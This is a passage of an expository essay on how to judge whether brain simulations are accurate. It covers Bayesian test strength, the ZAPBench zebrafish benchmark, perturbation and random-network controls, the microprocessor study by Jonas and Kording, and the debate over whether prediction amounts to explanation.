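Adding up the rows would be a mistake. IBM's cat-scale network and Shiu's fly brain both total 11, although Shiu's team confirmed dozens of predictions in living flies and IBM's team reported none. Eon's fly scores one point higher than Shiu's model because it adds a body to the same brain model. Linssen and Koene make the general objection that different improvements have no common measure. For example, nobody knows whether doubling the number of compartments in a neuron improves a simulation as much as storing its weights more precisely.

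The Digital Brain and CerebroSim have identical rows, but the Fudan group compared the Digital Brain with a brain scan, while the CerebroSim team didn't compare its model with anything. The scales record which parts a model contains, not whether those parts are right. Brunton's digital sphinx, which puts a worm's nervous system in a fly's body, would get a 3 for its connectome and a 3 for including all the worm's neurons. The scales don't measure whether the connectome and the body come from the same animal.

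### What makes a test strong

A test is useful to the extent that a wrong model would fail it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a scientist gives a model a 20 per cent chance of being right, and a right model would always pass a certain test. If half of all wrong models would also pass, a pass raises that chance to 33 per cent. If only one wrong model in a hundred would pass, a pass raises it to 96 per cent.

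Plausible-looking activity is the weakest evidence by this standard. Many networks of excitatory and inhibitory cells produce waves, rhythms or irregular firing, and a researcher who judges a plot lifelike by eye has not specified what would have counted as a failure. IBM's spreading waves and CerebroSim's "epileptic" plot are evidence of this kind.

Matching measured statistics is a better test because a model can fail it, but coarse statistics are easy to match. According to the review *Virtual brain models*, models that join whole brain regions by their known pathways can capture the brain's large-scale rhythms while leaving out dendrites, spike timing and plasticity. The review calls such models "locked-in" because they have no senses or muscles to connect them to the world. A match also counts for less if the modeller tuned the model to get it, as the Fudan group did when it fitted the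 Digital Brain to a scan. Schons notes that the scan was Jianfeng Feng's own, which makes the Digital Brain a rare case of a model compared with the individual it copies. Schons was not particularly surprised by the agreement, given the model's large size and the small amount of test data.

### Predicting held-out recordings

A modeller can avoid that problem by fitting the model to part of a recording and testing it on the rest. Until recently each group chose its own data and measure of error, so nobody could compare their results. The Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark, or ZAPBench, gives everyone the same test. Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 70,000 neurons in the brain of one larval zebrafish while it responded to visual scenes. Zebrafish larvae are so transparent that a microscope can be used to image the brain inside them. A program receives a stretch of the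 recording and must forecast each neuron's activity up to 32 frames ahead, about half a minute.

The score is the average size of the error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|y_{i,t}-\hat{y}_{i,t}\right|$$

where y is the recorded activity of neuron i at time t, ŷ the forecast, N the number of neurons and T the number of frames. An error means little without something to compare it with, so Lueckmann and colleagues also scored naive forecasts, which for example repeat a neuron's recent average. If a neuron's activity over four frames is 1, 3, 1 and 3, a program that always forecasts 2 has an error of 1. A model that understood the neuron's rhythm would have to do better than that.

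The first entrants beat the naive forecasts but left plenty of room for improvement. They were general programs for predicting time series and video, and none simulated a neuron. So a good score shows that a program has found regularities in the recording, which it can do without modeling their causes.

The microscope also took only about one frame a second, so the recording doesn't show the order in which neurons fired within each second. A model could get that order entirely wrong and still score well.

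ZAPBench is promising for brain simulation because biologists are mapping the synapses of the same fish whose neural activity was recorded. Once they finish, modellers will be able to compare forecasts of that activity made with the true wiring, shuffled wiring and no wiring. If the true wiring gives clearly better forecasts, it must contain information that the recording alone does not supply.

### Perturbations and behaviour

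Two models can reproduce every recording of an undisturbed brain and still imply different causes for the activity, as with the lobster circuit. Disturbing the brain can distinguish between them. Shiu's team used this kind of test when it predicted which neurons, when silenced, would stop a fly from feeding. The test required an intervention that had not been used to build the model, and it could have shown that the model was wrong about a specific cell.

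Such a test has limits. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation built from a wiring diagram as "a twin of the wiring", which modellers run with assumed dynamics and in a single state. It therefore limits point-neuron models to predictions about populations rather than single cells. A fly that is hungry, asleep or courting may respond differently to the same intervention, but Shiu's model does not include these states.

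People are most impressed when a simulation behaves like a real animal. In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and others proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an observer tries to tell a simulated animal from a living one by its behaviour. Schons reports that every current brain model fails this test because the simulated animals move slowly and repeat themselves.

Failing this test reveals a fault somewhere, but passing it may not show much about the brain model. The sphinx, for example, walked realistically with the wrong brain. The Carboncopies Foundation makes a similar point about Eon's virtual world, which is so simple that the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation proposes judging a model by how well it matches a living fly instead of how well it performs. A simulated fly should have the same internal compass activity as a living one when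 it turns, switch between states as a living fly does, and, if someone calls it an upload, hold the memories of one particular fly. The foundation acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on a full list of criteria.

A simulated body is still useful even if its movements don't prove that the brain simulation is accurate. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026), a review of embodied models, describes replaying an animal's recorded movements in a simulated body to work out quantities that experimenters could not measure, such as the forces on its legs. Modellers can then use the body and its controller to test hypotheses about how the animal moves.

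### Beating a random network

The random-network control, which can accompany any of the other tests, estimates the chance that a wrong model passes, the last term in Bayes' rule. In Shiu's sugar experiment, MN9 fired in every run with the fly's wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled weights, so the result favours the fly's wiring over shuffled wiring by about 100 to 1. That ratio does not apply to every other wrong model, such as one with the right wiring and the wrong neurons.

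A shuffled network is a fair control only if it gets the same tuning and training as the real one. Researchers can also choose how much of the wiring to scramble. Lappalainen's team removed only the wiring between individual cells. A network with completely random wiring would have been easier to beat and would have made the comparison less informative.

Most of the simulations in the table have no published control of this kind. Running one would take very little computing compared with the original simulation, at least for a fly, and would do more to settle the arguments about these simulations than adding another billion neurons.

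### A chip that nobody could explain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked what neuroscientists would learn from a simulation that passed all these tests. They studied the MOS 6502, the 1970s chip in the Atari 2600 games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors exactly. This gave them the equivalent of a perfect connectome, a perfect model of every cell and a complete recording. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

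*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* studied a simulated chip as if it were a brain. One experiment removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each video game the chip ran would still start.

| Result of removing one transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |
| Only one or two games failed | 385 |

A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might report finding Donkey Kong cells. Engineers know that the chip has no transistors specific to Donkey Kong. Each transistor is part of some general operation, such as adding or storing a number, and a game fails without it if the game happens to need that operation when it starts.

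Other standard methods gave similar results. Some transistors were active in proportion to the brightness of the point the chip had just drawn on the screen, much as some neurons respond to brightness, although their function is not to draw. Averaging the activity of neighbouring transistors produced rhythms like those that electrodes pick up in brains. Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found interesting structure but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

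The analogy is imperfect because engineers designed the chip in neat stages around a central clock, and a brain has no such design. Starting a game is also a crude measure of behaviour, and a patient experimenter could have written small programs to test one operation at a time. Some of the methods did pick out meaningful signals, including the clock. Even so, the experiment separates accuracy from explanation, which the tests above do not. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip faithfully, but the simulation did not explain the chip to anyone who lacked the right ideas about it.

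Simulating the chip let researchers remove its transistors one by one, which would have been impossible on a real chip. The ability to run such experiments is the strongest case for building faithful simulations, but that case depends on having methods that can make sense of the results.

### The case for toy models

*Not playing around*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that scientists should develop those methods on networks of a few neurons. For example, a tiny network makes it obvious how the method of removing one part at a time fails.

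Silencing cells one at a time can mislead an experimenter about what each cell does. For example, two cells might each send a spike to an output cell whenever a light comes on. If the output cell needs only one spike to fire, it still fires when either cell is silenced, so the experimenter will conclude that neither matters, even though silencing both stops the output. If it needs two spikes, silencing either cell stops the output, and the experimenter will conclude that each cell is solely responsible. These mistakes are easy to see in a network of three cells but hard to spot among 3,510 transistors or 302 neurons.

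The obvious remedy is to silence cells in combination. Testing all 45,451 pairs of the worm's 302 neurons would take a great deal of work, and testing all 2^302 possible combinations, about 8 × 10^90, would be impossible. Researchers therefore have to choose carefully which combinations to test. The essay describes a group that developed a method for doing this on a network with one hidden neuron and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

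The essay also argues that the size of a model should match the size of the question. Networks of one to four neurons can solve many of the simple choice tasks that psychologists use. Yet researchers modelled human behaviour in such tasks with Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about 1,000 times the number of connections in a fruit fly. The essay compares this to a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which mapmakers produce a map as large as the kingdom it shows.

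Toy models miss things that happen only in large networks. The essay concedes this for networks that recognise images, where successive layers respond to edges, then shapes, then objects. Blue Brain's researchers also could not have learned from a three-cell model that their rule for wiring inhibitory cells was wrong. Toy models are good for testing whether a method or an idea works, but researchers still have to check the idea against the brain.

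### Brunton and Mineault on prediction

Large networks that learn to predict brain activity have made this argument more pressing. Neuroscientists call them foundation models, networks trained on a large body of data that can then be adapted to many tasks. In 2026 Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that released or began building such models for human or mouse brains. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that in November, in The Journal of Neuroscience, Bing Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it and whether an explanation requires a model of the body.

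The best evidence that prediction can lead to explanation comes from a study of mice. Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford trained a network on the activity of visual neurons while mice watched action films. Weiler, in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, reports that the network could then predict how the neurons would respond to new visual inputs. The researchers used it to study how neurons connect, and found that cells tend to connect with others that respond to the same features, more than with those that respond to the same place in the scene. Tolias compared this to choosing friends "based on what they like and not where they are", according to Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function*. The network is no easier to understand than a brain, but the rule it led to can be stated in one sentence and tested by other laboratories.

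The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* also gives a reason to expect such models to succeed. Patterns of activity across a population of neurons are similar in different individuals, so a network can learn them by pooling data from many animals. If that is right, the success of these models is evidence that different brains share these patterns.

A model can also predict something without explaining it. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations both predict and explain the shape of a spike. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts them with AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes extremely well without giving people an account they could reason from. Part of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, philosophers offering guidelines for this debate ask researchers to define the word first, and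 then to specify which part of the model does the explaining and what it explains. By that standard, Tolias's wiring rule explains something about the mouse's visual cortex, but the network's accuracy alone does not.

Brunton's best argument, made in an essay in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), is that the brain is "approximately not connected to the external world except through the body". It receives everything through sense organs and does everything through muscles and joints. A springy leg does some of the work of walking, so the same command from the brain will produce different steps in different bodies. Each step also changes what the animal senses next. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* calls these properties biomechanics and feedback. A model that learns only from neural activity, often recorded in animals whose heads experimenters have clamped under a microscope, may predict that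 activity without representing what it is for.

Brunton, who built the sphinx, and Mineault, who examined the fly's video games, have both warned against reading too much into what a simulation can do. Brunton also accepts that researchers can study parts of the nervous system in isolation, so whether a simulation needs a body depends on the question. The Stanford group found its wiring rule with a network that has no limbs, but a modeller explaining how a fly recovers from a stumble would have to include the legs, where the stumble begins.
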